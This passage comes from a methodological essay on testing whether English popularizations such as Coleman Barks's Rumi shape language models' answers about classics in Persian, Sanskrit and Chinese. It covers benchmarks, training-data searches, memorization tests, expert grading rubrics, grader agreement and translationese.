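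For Chinese, she enters a short phrase in traditional characters in the Chinese Text Project, an online library of pre-modern texts. She searches the *Dao De Jing*, then other early works such as the *Zhuangzi*, then later ones. For Sanskrit, she downloads files from GRETIL, a collection of Indian texts hosted in Göttingen. The files are mostly in Roman letters, so she converts the quotation to the same spelling. She then searches for a few letters from inside a word, because neighbouring words fuse. If the quotation isn't in the *Gita*, she tries the rest of the *Mahabharata* (the epic that contains the *Gita*) and the Upanishads.

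Failing to find a framing in the original work is more conclusive when the work is short. The *Dao De Jing* has about 5,000 characters and the *Gita* about 700 verses, so a specialist can check the whole text. The *Masnavi* alone has around 25,000 couplets, and Rumi also wrote thousands of lyrics and quatrains.

A line that seems to exist only in English may come from a variant manuscript. In one famous line by Hafez, the travellers are "ship-seated" in some copies and "ship-broken" in others, so a search for one wording may miss the other. In the received text of chapter 41 of the *Dao De Jing*, a great vessel is completed late, but one of the Mawangdui manuscripts has a character that may mean it is never completed. The Kashmiri version of the *Gita* has some extra verses. The tester should consult a critical edition that lists the variants before calling a line English-only.

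Misattributions that began in the source language also cause false alarms. Posters across India carry a Hindi "essence of the *Gita*", which says that whatever happened was for the best, but this text isn't in the poem. Chinese writers often credit Laozi with saying that the great Way is extremely simple, but the *Dao De Jing* doesn't contain the line. The Persian invitation to "come, come again" is a similar case. To count as English-only, a line should have no original, and its English version should be older than any in the source language.

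If the lookup does find an original, the quotation is genuine, but the explanation around it may still follow Barks.

The tester can also turn this check into an experiment. A native writer translates into Persian 50 lines that are credited to Rumi only in English, and writes 50 new, unpublished lines in the same style. The tester then asks the model who wrote each line and allows "unknown" as an answer. If the model credits Rumi with, hypothetically, 60 percent of the translated lines and 20 percent of the new ones, it has learned some of the false attributions. If it credits him with 60 percent of both sets, it is guessing from the style.

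### Can the model quote the verse at all?

When a Persian line has no original, the model may also have invented it, as models commonly do. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested seven models on the ghazals, or short lyrics in couplets, of Hafez and Sa'di, whom Iranians often quote from memory. The sample was 50 ghazals by each poet, 936 couplets in all. The model received the poet's name and the first half of a couplet. In the completion task it had to write the second half, and an answer counted as correct if at most about a fifth of the characters differed from the printed edition. In the recognition task it chose the second half from three options. Both wrong options were by the same poet and in the same metre, and one came from the same ghazal.

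The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. Only three of the seven took the Sa'di test.

| Model | Hafez, completion | Hafez, recognition | Sa'di, completion | Sa'di, recognition | Shakespeare, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 92.9 | 2.6 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6 | 58.9 | 0.4 | 61.2 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1 | 50.9 | 0.4 | 56.0 | 80.3 |
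| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 66.0 | – | – | 96.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7 | 46.3 | – | – | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 51.6 | – | – | 6.0 |

All the recognition scores are above the 33 percent expected from guessing, but only GPT-5.2 completed more than a tenth of the Hafez couplets. The usual errors were made-up lines, prose paraphrases and lines from other ghazals. Adding a prose explanation of the couplet raised recognition of Hafez to 90 percent or more for every model except Llama, but a model can use the explanation to pick the option with the right meaning without knowing the verse.

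GPT-5.2 scored 44.5 percent on Hafez but only 2.6 percent on Sa'di, so a model's knowledge of one Persian poet is a poor guide to its knowledge of another. *GhazalBench* doesn't include Rumi, and newer models may do better. Judging by the Shakespeare column, some models can quote an English classic almost perfectly and a Persian one hardly at all. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh caution that sonnets and ghazals differ in form as well as language.

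Testers can check an answer by its quotations only if the model can quote the original text, so they should first run a completion test on the passages in their answer key. Where the model fails, they should put the original verse in the question and judge only the explanation.

### Searching the training text

In their first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training set made from archived web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents matched if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. When no sequence repeats within a document, this similarity is

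shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document 1 × sequences in document 2)

Two documents that each have 100 sequences and share 20 of them score exactly 0.2. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the 0.2 threshold. One judged that 85.6 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did.

Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the scripted wording had spread elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found 41 matches for every page from Chinese Wikipedia, but that ratio compares copied wording with whole web addresses. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

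An equivalent search for Rumi would look for Barks's lines in the English part of CulturaX and for the commentators' lines in the Persian part. It would give the first real count of how much popular and native text about the *Masnavi* a typical training set contains. The matching rule would have to change because popular poems are short. If a page with 1,000 five-word sequences quotes a whole poem with 25, its score is 25 ÷ √(25 × 1,000), or about 0.16, which is too low to match. A better measure would be the share of the poem's sequences that appear on the page.

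Finding many such pages would show that developers who use CulturaX train their models on a lot of Barks's work, but not that his framing affects the answers. A commercial model could have been trained on a lot of his work even if CulturaX has few such pages, since its developers may have added other text, including whole books.

The tester can search all the training data of a fully open model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo models and offers a tool to search it, OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues. Given an answer, OLMoTrace finds every stretch of words that also appears in the training data, leaving out any that fall within a longer match. The search takes about 4.5 seconds across 3.2 billion documents because an index sorts the positions in the data by the text that follows them, as a dictionary sorts words. The tool then keeps the stretches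 whose words are rarest taken together, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 promises the same traceability for a newer family of models.

Exact matching can't connect a Persian sentence with the English page behind it, because the two share no words. Even within one language, it works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrasing breaks up matches in prose in the same way.

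For a Persian answer, OLMoTrace can find only Persian pages with the same wording, or pages that share an English phrase the answer left untranslated. A matching Persian page is worth reading because it may credit Barks, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the answer. If the search finds nothing, that rules out only verbatim copying. A tester could translate the answer into English before searching, but the search would then use the translator's wording instead of the model's.

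### Testing for memorized phrases

Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models, but they can test what the models memorized. In their second study, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and asked for the rest. They counted a phrase as memorized if less than 40 percent of the model's ending had to be edited to match the real one. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

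Models memorize only a little of their training text, so a rate of 3 percent is good evidence that they were trained on far more of this material. A low rate would be weak evidence that they weren't, especially as later training can make a model less likely to continue a text. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh compared two small models before and after such training, and the share of Shakespeare's lines completed fell from 8.3 to 2.0 percent for one model and from 20.6 to 4.6 percent for the other. The prompts also differed, so the training may not explain the whole drop.

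For Rumi, the tester would compare how much of Barks's text the model can complete with how much it can complete of equally long samples from Nicholson's translation and from Persian commentaries. A model that completes far more of Barks has learned the popular version better than the scholarly ones. Barks's line about the field is so famous that most large models can probably complete it in English, so the tester would still need to find out whether the model connects it with Persian words.

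In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify English novels from translated passages. They used Microsoft's software to translate passages from 20 novels into six languages in which they could find no published translation of those books, including Maithili, a language of India and Nepal related to Hindi. The models were very unlikely to have seen these translations before, but GPT-4o named the book and its author for 69.4 percent of the passages. For newly published books, accuracy was close to zero.

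Much of this depended on characters' names. When the researchers hid the name in each passage, average accuracy across all the models fell from 36.5 to 6.7 percent on the new translations and from 63.8 to 33.6 percent on the original English. So models can connect a new translation with an English book, but the connection is weak without a distinctive name. Barks's lines about the field contain no names, though they are far better known than an ordinary passage from a novel. A question about the quatrain will also usually mention Mowlana, and his name may be a sufficient cue.

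The tester could give a model a new Persian translation of Barks's lines and a plain Persian paraphrase of the quatrain, both without the poet's name, and ask whose they are. If the model identifies Rumi more often from Barks's lines, it has linked the American version with Persian wording. Unlike Srivastava and colleagues, she can't be sure that the translation is new to the model, because Persian translations of Barks may already be online. Even if the model recognizes neither text, it might still use Barks's framing when asked about Mowlana by name.

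### Changing the training data

Only the third of Waight and colleagues' studies tests a cause directly. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. All three were then trained in the same way, in English, to answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that hadn't been given the extra Chinese training.

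All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer that the judge rated more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the model trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

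The comparison with other state-controlled news makes this convincing, since it shows that the subject and the language alone were not responsible. But the model was trained on these documents last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They found similar results with Llama 3.1.

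A tester could do the same with an open model that already writes good Persian. She would train one copy further on English popular text about Rumi, another on English scholarship about him, and a third on English popular spirituality that doesn't mention him, then ask all three about the *Masnavi* in Persian. If Barks's framing appeared in 45 percent of the first copy's answers, 25 percent of the second's and 30 percent of the third's (all invented figures), popular text about Rumi would have added 15 points beyond the effect of popular spirituality in general. If all three rates were the same, the additional text would have had no effect on the Persian answers, though the model's earlier training might already have made Barks's framing as common as such text could make it.

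Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese documents influenced answers most in Chinese, and that this influence carried over best to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. English answers changed too, but English and Persian share hardly any tokens, so Barks's influence on Persian answers could be weak. The results in *OWL* give more support to leakage, but recognizing a book is easier than adopting its interpretation.

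Adding text also doesn't show what would happen if it were left out. Measuring leakage as defined requires training two models from scratch, one with the English popular text and one without. A university could do this with small models, but their Persian answers about Rumi may contain too little information to show any framing worth measuring.

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a document without retraining. For a training document *d* and an answer *a*, the estimate is

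influence ≈ ∇L(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

L measures how improbable a text is under the model, and ∇L lists how L would change with a small change to each parameter. H describes how quickly those changes vary. A large positive value means that more training on *d* would make *a* more probable. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of parameters, and in 2025 Liu and colleagues considered the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

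Researchers now use this method on open models for narrower questions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated which training documents shaped a model's answers about other people's beliefs and feelings. In September, Ai2 (2026) described how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open data to trace unwanted behaviour to later training. The same approach might show whether a comforting tone in answers about Rumi comes from example conversations rather than from Barks.

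Influence functions don't need shared words, so in principle they could connect a Persian answer with an English page, but they can still miss the connection. To save computation, researchers often score only some of the documents, and if they choose those whose wording is similar to the answer's, they exclude English pages before scoring begins. The method also measures each page's influence on the whole Persian answer, so pages from which the model learned ordinary Persian prose may rank above the page from which it learned the framing. And if the model learned the framing from thousands of pages, each one's influence may be too small to notice.

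A tester could reduce the second problem by writing two Persian answers in the same style, one with Barks's framing and one with the commentators'. She would then look for documents that make the first answer more probable than the second. Nobody appears to have tried this with a classic.

### Auditing commercial models

Searching the full training text, retraining and influence functions all require an open model. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues relied on memorized phrases and audits. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell the original language. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time, and 52.8 percent of the time for questions that weren't about China. LLM judges found the same tendency in four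 models, from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

The fifth study repeated this with real users' questions to ChatGPT and questions posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the pattern held. The sixth covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Using 4,941 prompts, Waight and colleagues found that models' answers tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language than in English if the country had less press freedom. The pattern mostly held when they compared against Chinese or Spanish instead of English. These audits began in late 2023 with models that are now old, but the researchers' website has replications of the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models.

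The audits alone can't establish a cause, since ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their government more favourably than English writers do. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six. That seems right, mainly because the retraining experiment and the study of 37 countries have quite different weaknesses.

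A tester can adapt the fourth study to Rumi by using the paired prompts from the previous section. Waight and colleagues could use English as their baseline because Chinese state media has less influence on it, but English is the suspected source for Rumi, so the control work serves as the baseline instead. The fifth study is simpler to adapt because the tester only needs questions that Persian speakers have actually asked about Mowlana, many of which are probably about their own lives.

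The sixth study suggests a test that nobody seems to have run on classics. Instead of 37 countries, the tester would take 30 or 40 works and measure the ratio of English popular text to native commentary for each. If leakage is common, source-language answers should contain more English popular markers for works with a higher ratio. Works that are famous in English are often famous at home too, so the sample should include some that are famous only at home. Each work also needs its own answer key, so a tester with limited money might begin with ten Persian poets.

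## How should experts grade the answers?

To count how often a framing appears in Persian answers, somebody has to decide whether each answer contains it. Almost any reader can spot a marker such as "a place beyond right and wrong", but only someone who knows the commentaries can tell whether an answer agrees with any of them.

The closest published study is in Persian. Behnamfar and Khosravi (2025), in *Examining the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots to explain the first 18 couplets of the *Masnavi*. Behnamfar is a professor of Persian literature at the University of Birjand in Iran, and Khosravi is an engineer there.

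### Three chatbots on the reed's lament

The researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two questions in Persian, one about the meaning of each couplet and the other about the overall understanding of all 18. They ran Claude in both its "explanatory" and "formal" styles. They judged the answers on literal sense, symbols and metaphors, and cultural and literary context.

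They found that the models generally paraphrased the literal meaning well, with some slips. The passage ends with *vassalam*, which here means roughly "and that is all", but Gemini replaced it with a word for greetings. When explaining single couplets, Claude mostly restated the Persian in simpler Persian. ChatGPT and Gemini also explained that the reed stands for a human being cut off from God.

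The models missed much of the background. Behnamfar and Khosravi connect couplet 4, on the longing to return to one's origin, with the Qur'anic verse about belonging to God and returning to Him. No model mentioned this verse. In couplet 7, the reed's secret is close to its lament, but eyes and ears lack the light to perceive it. Couplet 8 illustrates this with the soul, which is close to the body although nobody is allowed to see it. The models explained couplet 8 as a separate statement about body and soul.

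Couplet 12 calls the reed both a poison and an antidote. Behnamfar and Khosravi relate this to *sama'*, the Sufi practice of listening to music, which harms those who listen out of lust and heals those who listen with the heart. Gemini wrote about the double effect of "music and art".

In couplet 5, the reed keeps company with the *badhalan* and the *khoshhalan*. All the models took these to be sad and happy people, but Behnamfar and Khosravi interpret them as non-mystics and mystics. The answers resemble Barks's version, in which the reed mingles with the laughing and the grieving, but the models could have read the couplet this way without Barks. Nicholson's scholarly translation also has unhappy and rejoicing people, and *khoshhal* is the ordinary modern Persian word for "happy".

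### What the study cannot settle

The study didn't test the models in English, so it can't show whether they would have mentioned the Qur'an more or less often in that language. The researchers knew which chatbot had written each answer, gave no numerical scores and didn't measure whether they agreed with each other. They also faulted the models for leaving out puns, Qur'anic sources and manuscript variants, although the questions asked only for the meaning.

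Claude's answers depended a lot on the question. It mentioned no symbolism when explaining the first couplet. When asked about the whole passage, it explained that the reed stands for the perfect human and the human soul, separated from the world of meaning. So it could produce a mystical reading that it had left out of its first answer.

Like other omissions, a missing Qur'anic reference is about as likely in a short answer as in one that follows Barks. Suppose a model that follows Barks leaves out the verse about returning to God 95 percent of the time, and a model that just gives short answers leaves it out 90 percent of the time. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the omission is almost no evidence of leakage.

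The details ChatGPT and Gemini included are slight evidence against Barks's influence. In the line about being parted from a friend or beloved, Gemini added "God" in brackets, which made its answer more religious than the couplet's wording requires.

### A rubric with separate scores

The remedy is to score the popular markers in an answer separately from its native content. Behnamfar and Khosravi's criteria cover native content but not popular markers. A grader with an answer key can give five scores:

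- Literal accuracy runs from 0 to 2. An answer gets 2 if it reports correctly what the lines say, and 1 if it makes a small mistake.
- Fit with an attested reading also runs from 0 to 2. The grader names the reading in the key that the answer follows, and gives 1 if the answer has only part of it.
- For popular markers, the grader counts how many of the markers in the key appear in the answer.
- For invented quotations, the grader counts the lines that the answer credits to the author but that have no known original.
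- Acknowledgement of disagreement gets 1 if the answer mentions that commentators differ, and 2 if it correctly describes at least two of their readings.

The people who will use these scales should help write them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) presents criteria developed with specialists in this way.

Here are two invented answers to the question "What is the reed complaining about?" Real answers would be in Persian.

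Answer A: "The reed complains because it has lost its reed-bed. It stands for human speech, since everything we say is a longing for home. As Mowlana writes elsewhere, 'Every word is a traveller looking for its own door.'"

Answer B: "The reed complains because it has lost its reed-bed and wants to go back. Its sad voice makes men and women weep. Commentators have explained these lines in different ways."

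| What the grader scores | Scale | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal accuracy | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fit with an attested reading | 0–2 | 0 | 0 |
| Popular markers | count | 1 | 0 |
| Invented quotations | count | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement of disagreement | 0–2 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A contains the marker from Barks's introduction, that all language is a longing for home, so under the rule for using the answer key it is a likely case of leakage. Answer B is just vague. A grader who looked only for native content would miss this difference and rate the two about equally, because neither mentions God, the soul or the Qur'an. The quotation in A strengthens the case only if the tester can show that it is an English-only quotation and not the model's invention.

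The tester shouldn't add the scores together. If each marker lowered the total by a point, an accurate answer with two markers would get the same total as an inaccurate one with none.

### Blind grading and human answers

Graders may read an answer differently if they know which company's model wrote it or that the tester expects leakage in it. The tester should remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. She can't hide whether an answer is about Rumi or Sana'i, but she can avoid telling the graders that Sana'i is the control.

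*Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025), a useful precedent, tested a model of classical Chinese on the meanings of words in old texts. It gave two graduate students in the subject three answers to each item, including human ones, in random order and without names.

For the leakage test, the tester can mix short passages by Jami, Foruzanfar and other commentators in with the models' answers. A native writer should first put these passages into the plain modern Persian of a chatbot, because graders may otherwise recognize the commentators or reward their style rather than their reading. If graders mark down a three-sentence passage from Foruzanfar, as well as the models' answers, for not citing the Qur'an, they are demanding more than a commentator would say in that space.

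The tester should also plant passages with known markers, such as a Persian version of Barks's introduction to the reed's song, to measure how often each grader misses a marker. The commentators' passages show how often each grader reports a marker that isn't there. The tester should include some answers twice to check whether each grader judges them the same way both times.

### Graders from more than one school

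*Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Mandikal, 2024) is an early example of expert grading in Indian philosophy, now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. Mandikal built a chatbot that searched transcripts of more than 750 hours of talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, who teaches Advaita Vedanta, Shankara's school, at the Vedanta Society of New York. Five computational linguists and three experts in the philosophy compared the chatbot with a version without search and preferred the one with search 81 percent of the time.

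All three experts had close ties to the same Vedanta Society. Such a panel was reasonable for judging whether the chatbot conveyed one teacher's talks, but it would be a poor one for a leakage test. Experts from Shankara's school might mark Ramanuja's explanation of *Gita* 2.47 as a mistake. The talks were also about 97 percent English and were for the general public, so their transcripts would count as English popular text under the answer key. Someone who had studied the *Gita* through such talks might be so used to an English popular framing that it seemed correct.

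Even the grade for factual accuracy can depend on who is grading. Mandikal dates the *Gita* to 3000 BC and notes that scholars haven't reached a consensus, but academic historians generally date it more than 2,500 years later.

A panel for the *Gita* could include one scholar from each of the Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva traditions, and an academic Sanskritist. For Rumi, the tester might want someone who shares Gamard's Islamic reading and someone who shares Sedaghat's "antinomian" one. She should also ask all the graders which language they first read the work in.

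At least two graders should read each answer. In *Chandomitra* (2025), three people with PhDs in Sanskrit graded 40 samples of computer-generated verse. But they graded separate sets of 15, 15 and 10, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the graders agreed.

### How much do the graders agree?

Two graders can agree often by chance. If each marks 90 percent of answers as free of popular markers without reading them, they will still agree on about 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

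κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Wang, Si and Wang (2026) had language models look for places where the *Book of Han*, a first-century Chinese history, reuses the *Analects* of Confucius. Two experts independently judged all 3,489 places that the models proposed and classified the ones they accepted. The experts agreed well on whether the history marks a passage as borrowed (κ = 0.77), but much less on the purpose of the borrowing (0.32) or the attitude expressed (0.27). They gave the same label for attitude 77 percent of the time, but would have done so 68 percent of the time by chance.

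Similarly, graders using the rubric will probably agree mostly on whether an answer contains a particular marker, and less often on whether it fits Jami's reading. The tester should therefore report kappa separately for each score.

A low kappa can also mean only that one grader is stricter than the other. One of the two experts accepted 55.3 percent of the proposed places and the other accepted 99.4 percent. Kappa calculated from their counts is about 0.01, yet the stricter expert never accepted a place that the lenient one rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude that the experts applied the same criterion with different strictness, although the lenient expert rejected just 20 places, which is little evidence for that conclusion. Practicing on the same sample answers first might have narrowed the gap.

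A third expert settled the disputed cases. When the researchers used only the stricter expert's judgments, the share of each model's proposals counted as valid fell by 9 to 23 percentage points, but the ranking of the twelve models hardly changed. In a leakage test, the gap between the rates for Rumi and Sana'i should likewise depend less on the graders' strictness than the rate for either poet does, provided the same graders read both sets of answers.

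### When both graders have a good case

Experts sometimes disagree about more than how strict to be. In the *Book of Han*, a courtier praises the crown prince as diligent and fond of learning, a phrase from the *Analects*. Both experts accepted it as an unmarked, word-for-word quotation, but one thought the phrase supports the courtier's claim, and the other thought the courtier applies Confucius's standard to a living person. The two readings can't be decided between from the wording alone, and the researchers count 345 cases like this. They had the third expert choose, which gives each case a single answer but leaves the disagreement out of the answer key.

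Averaging the graders' scores is no better. In couplet 9 of the *Masnavi*, the reed's cry is fire and not wind, and Rumi writes *nist bad*, "may he be nothing", of anyone who lacks this fire. Behnamfar and Khosravi report that most commentators, including Foruzanfar, read this as a curse, while Nicholson and the Turkish scholar Gölpınarlı read it as a prayer that such a person may lose himself in God. If an answer calls the line a curse, a grader who agrees with Foruzanfar might give it 2 for correctness and one who agrees with Gölpınarlı might give it 0. The average would be 1, the same score both might give a vague answer.

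Under the rubric, graders avoid this by recording which attested reading an answer follows, whether or not they accept it. Both graders should then give the answer a 2 for fit. Barks turns the same words into an instruction to "be that empty", which is too close to Gölpınarlı's reading to be a good marker of Barks's influence.

If graders still disagree about fit, the tester should keep all their labels and calculate leakage separately for each grader. If the estimates were 22, 28 and 31 percentage points (invented figures), the finding wouldn't depend on whose view of Rumi the tester adopts, but with estimates of 2, 15 and 31 points it would. A third expert should settle only questions of fact, such as whether a quoted line is in the *Masnavi*.

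### Should graders read translations?

Graders can see whether an answer is in Persian or English, and this may affect the scores they give. Translating all the answers into one language would hide the original language and let people who don't read Persian help with the grading.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, from January 2026, gives some support for this. Its researchers used an LLM judge to grade answers to 20 requests for advice, on subjects such as sleep and investing. They had another model translate some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. The researchers conclude that the Hindi answers were worse, and that an answer's language doesn't affect the judge's score. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers were worse, but it doesn't rule out that language affected the judge's scores.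 Translation in either direction could also have raised or lowered them.

The judge usually labelled answers with the culture associated with their original language, even after translation into English, so the translations hadn't erased the cultural content. But the judge's instructions let it use idioms and linguistic patterns as clues, and some of these may have survived translation. One of the supposedly neutral questions also gave a house price in lakhs, a unit used in India.

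Advice about sleep is easier to translate than an explanation of Rumi. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), a collection for testing Sanskrit translation, compares seven good English translations of 100 *Gita* verses and finds large differences in wording. It also notes that many core religious and philosophical concepts have no direct English equivalent. If a translator rendered *kufr* in a Persian answer as "wrongdoing" instead of "unbelief", the translation would contain one of Barks's markers even though the original answer didn't.

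The main grading should use the answers in their original language. To find out whether graders can judge a particular marker reliably from translations, the tester can have bilingual graders read 50 answers in both the original and translation, several weeks apart. If their judgments of the marker differ for 2 answers, translation probably does little harm, but 12 differences would be too many (both figures are invented). Graders should always check literal accuracy and quotations in the original language.

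### Can a language model do the grading?

The worked example with Rumi and Sana'i has 800 answers, so using two graders per answer requires 1,600 sets of scores, and few people are qualified to give them. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), which matched classical texts in four languages with their translations, used LLM judges because experts couldn't be recruited for all four.

But an LLM judge has probably been trained on much the same web pages as the model it is grading. If most of its training text about Rumi follows Barks, it may treat Barks's framing as correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that judges favour their own writing, and later work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to them. The same preference could raise the score of a Persian answer that uses a popular framing, though nobody appears to have tested this with a classic.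 Repeating the judgment wouldn't reveal the problem, because judges can give very consistent scores that correlate only weakly with human ones.

Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, found a similar problem. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 Tang-style poems and graded one another's. Compared with human experts, they overrated poems that imitate the style but break the strict rules of the form. In their own poems, all six models also failed to associate willows with sadness, although the willow is a standard Chinese symbol of parting. A model that hasn't learned this association is unlikely to notice when another model leaves it out. Only one expert rated each of the 150 poems in the human comparison, so the experts might also have disagreed with one another.

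Checking a judge against another model doesn't solve this. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* tested Command A, a Cohere model, on answers that another Cohere model had been asked to write at five levels of quality. No human graded those answers, so a good result might only mean that the two models apply similar standards.

The tester should compare the judge with experts, measuring both their overall agreement and how many of the experts' marked errors the judge finds. *When Do Agents Help?* cites a test in Pāli, the language of early Buddhist scripture, in which a panel of three models agreed with a human author's labels on 80 percent of 300 items. But the panel found only about half of the errors the author marked.

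A judge that missed half of the popular markers would seriously distort an estimate of leakage. If it catches a share *s* of the answers that have the popular framing and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't, then

reported rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

In the worked example, the true Persian rates are 40 percent for Rumi and 10 percent for Sana'i. If *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05 (invented figures), the measured rates are 23 percent and 9.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 13.5. If the judge treats Barks's framing as Rumi's own meaning, it may catch only 30 percent of the Rumi cases. The measured rate for Rumi would then be 15 percent, and the gap 5.5 points.

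The tester can correct for this by using expert grades to estimate *s* and *f* separately for each poet and language. Estimating *s* to within about 15 points takes around 40 answers that the experts agree have the framing. If the models don't produce enough of these, native writers can write some.

A narrow question also makes the judge's own view of Rumi matter less. The tester can give the judge the answer key and ask whether the answer treats all language as a longing for home, rather than whether it is faithful to Rumi. An answer key helped GPT-4o in the same way in the study of Persian allusions.

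Using LLM judges from several companies may also help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did. But judges from different companies may still have learned about Rumi from the same American popularizations, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Experts should grade the answers on which the judges disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

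## How does translated-sounding language distort the test?

A Persian answer about Rumi can follow Foruzanfar closely and still contain translationese, the wording and sentence structure typical of translated text. A grader who reads such stiff, foreign-sounding Persian may suspect that the ideas came from English too. Ideas that do come from Barks can also appear in graceful Persian.

Translationese is often grammatical, so a reader who doesn't know the language needs examples. A constructed example in Persian is *eshq dar Masnavi naqsh-e mohemmi bazi mikonad*, word for word "love in the *Masnavi* an important role plays". Persian speakers understand this, but it is more natural to say that love "has" (*darad*) an important role. In Hindi, a literal translation of "at the end of the day, the *Gita* is about action" would start with *din ke ant mein*, which normally refers to the evening.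 The natural word is *akhirkar*, "ultimately".

In a Chinese essay about a table-tennis contest, Llama 3.1 wrote *shenglizhe bei xuanbu chulai*, "the winner was announced". Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, explain that the sentence is correct but sounds too formal, because Chinese uses the passive much less than English does. Models have similar trouble with Persian idioms. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), GPT-4.1 did best at translating English idioms and proverbs into their Persian equivalents, with 65 percent correct, but it often translated them literally instead.

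### How researchers measure it

Guo and colleagues compared whole collections of text. They had six open models describe 3,722 popular Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French, then compared the models' word frequencies with those of articles by native writers. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

P and Q are the human and model word frequencies, M is their average, and D measures how far one set of frequencies is from another. In Chinese, two samples of human writing diverged by 25.9 percent, while the models diverged from human writing by 33.3 to 41.0 percent. In English, the best model diverged from human writing almost as little as two human samples diverged from each other.

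The researchers also counted grammatical patterns. Pronoun-auxiliary-verb sequences, such as "they were married", occurred 175 times per 40,000 in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. These counts are better evidence of an English accent than the divergence is, because models also differ from human writers when they write in English.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to distinguish native text from human translations using features such as sentence length, common words and sequences of parts of speech. The classifier labelled 60 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German passages and 38 percent of Llama 3.3's as translated, although the models had written them directly in German. The rates were similar in Spanish but lower in Greek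 and Pashto. The researchers can't tell whether this happens because the models' internal processing is close to English or because the models are imitating translated training text.

People notice much less of this than the classifier does. A native speaker who read a small sample of single German sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier had passages of about 2,000 tokens. But the models avoid the words that most obviously suggest translation, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), while their use of very common words such as *auch* ("also") is closer to translators' use. Guo and colleagues gave up on human ratings because their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

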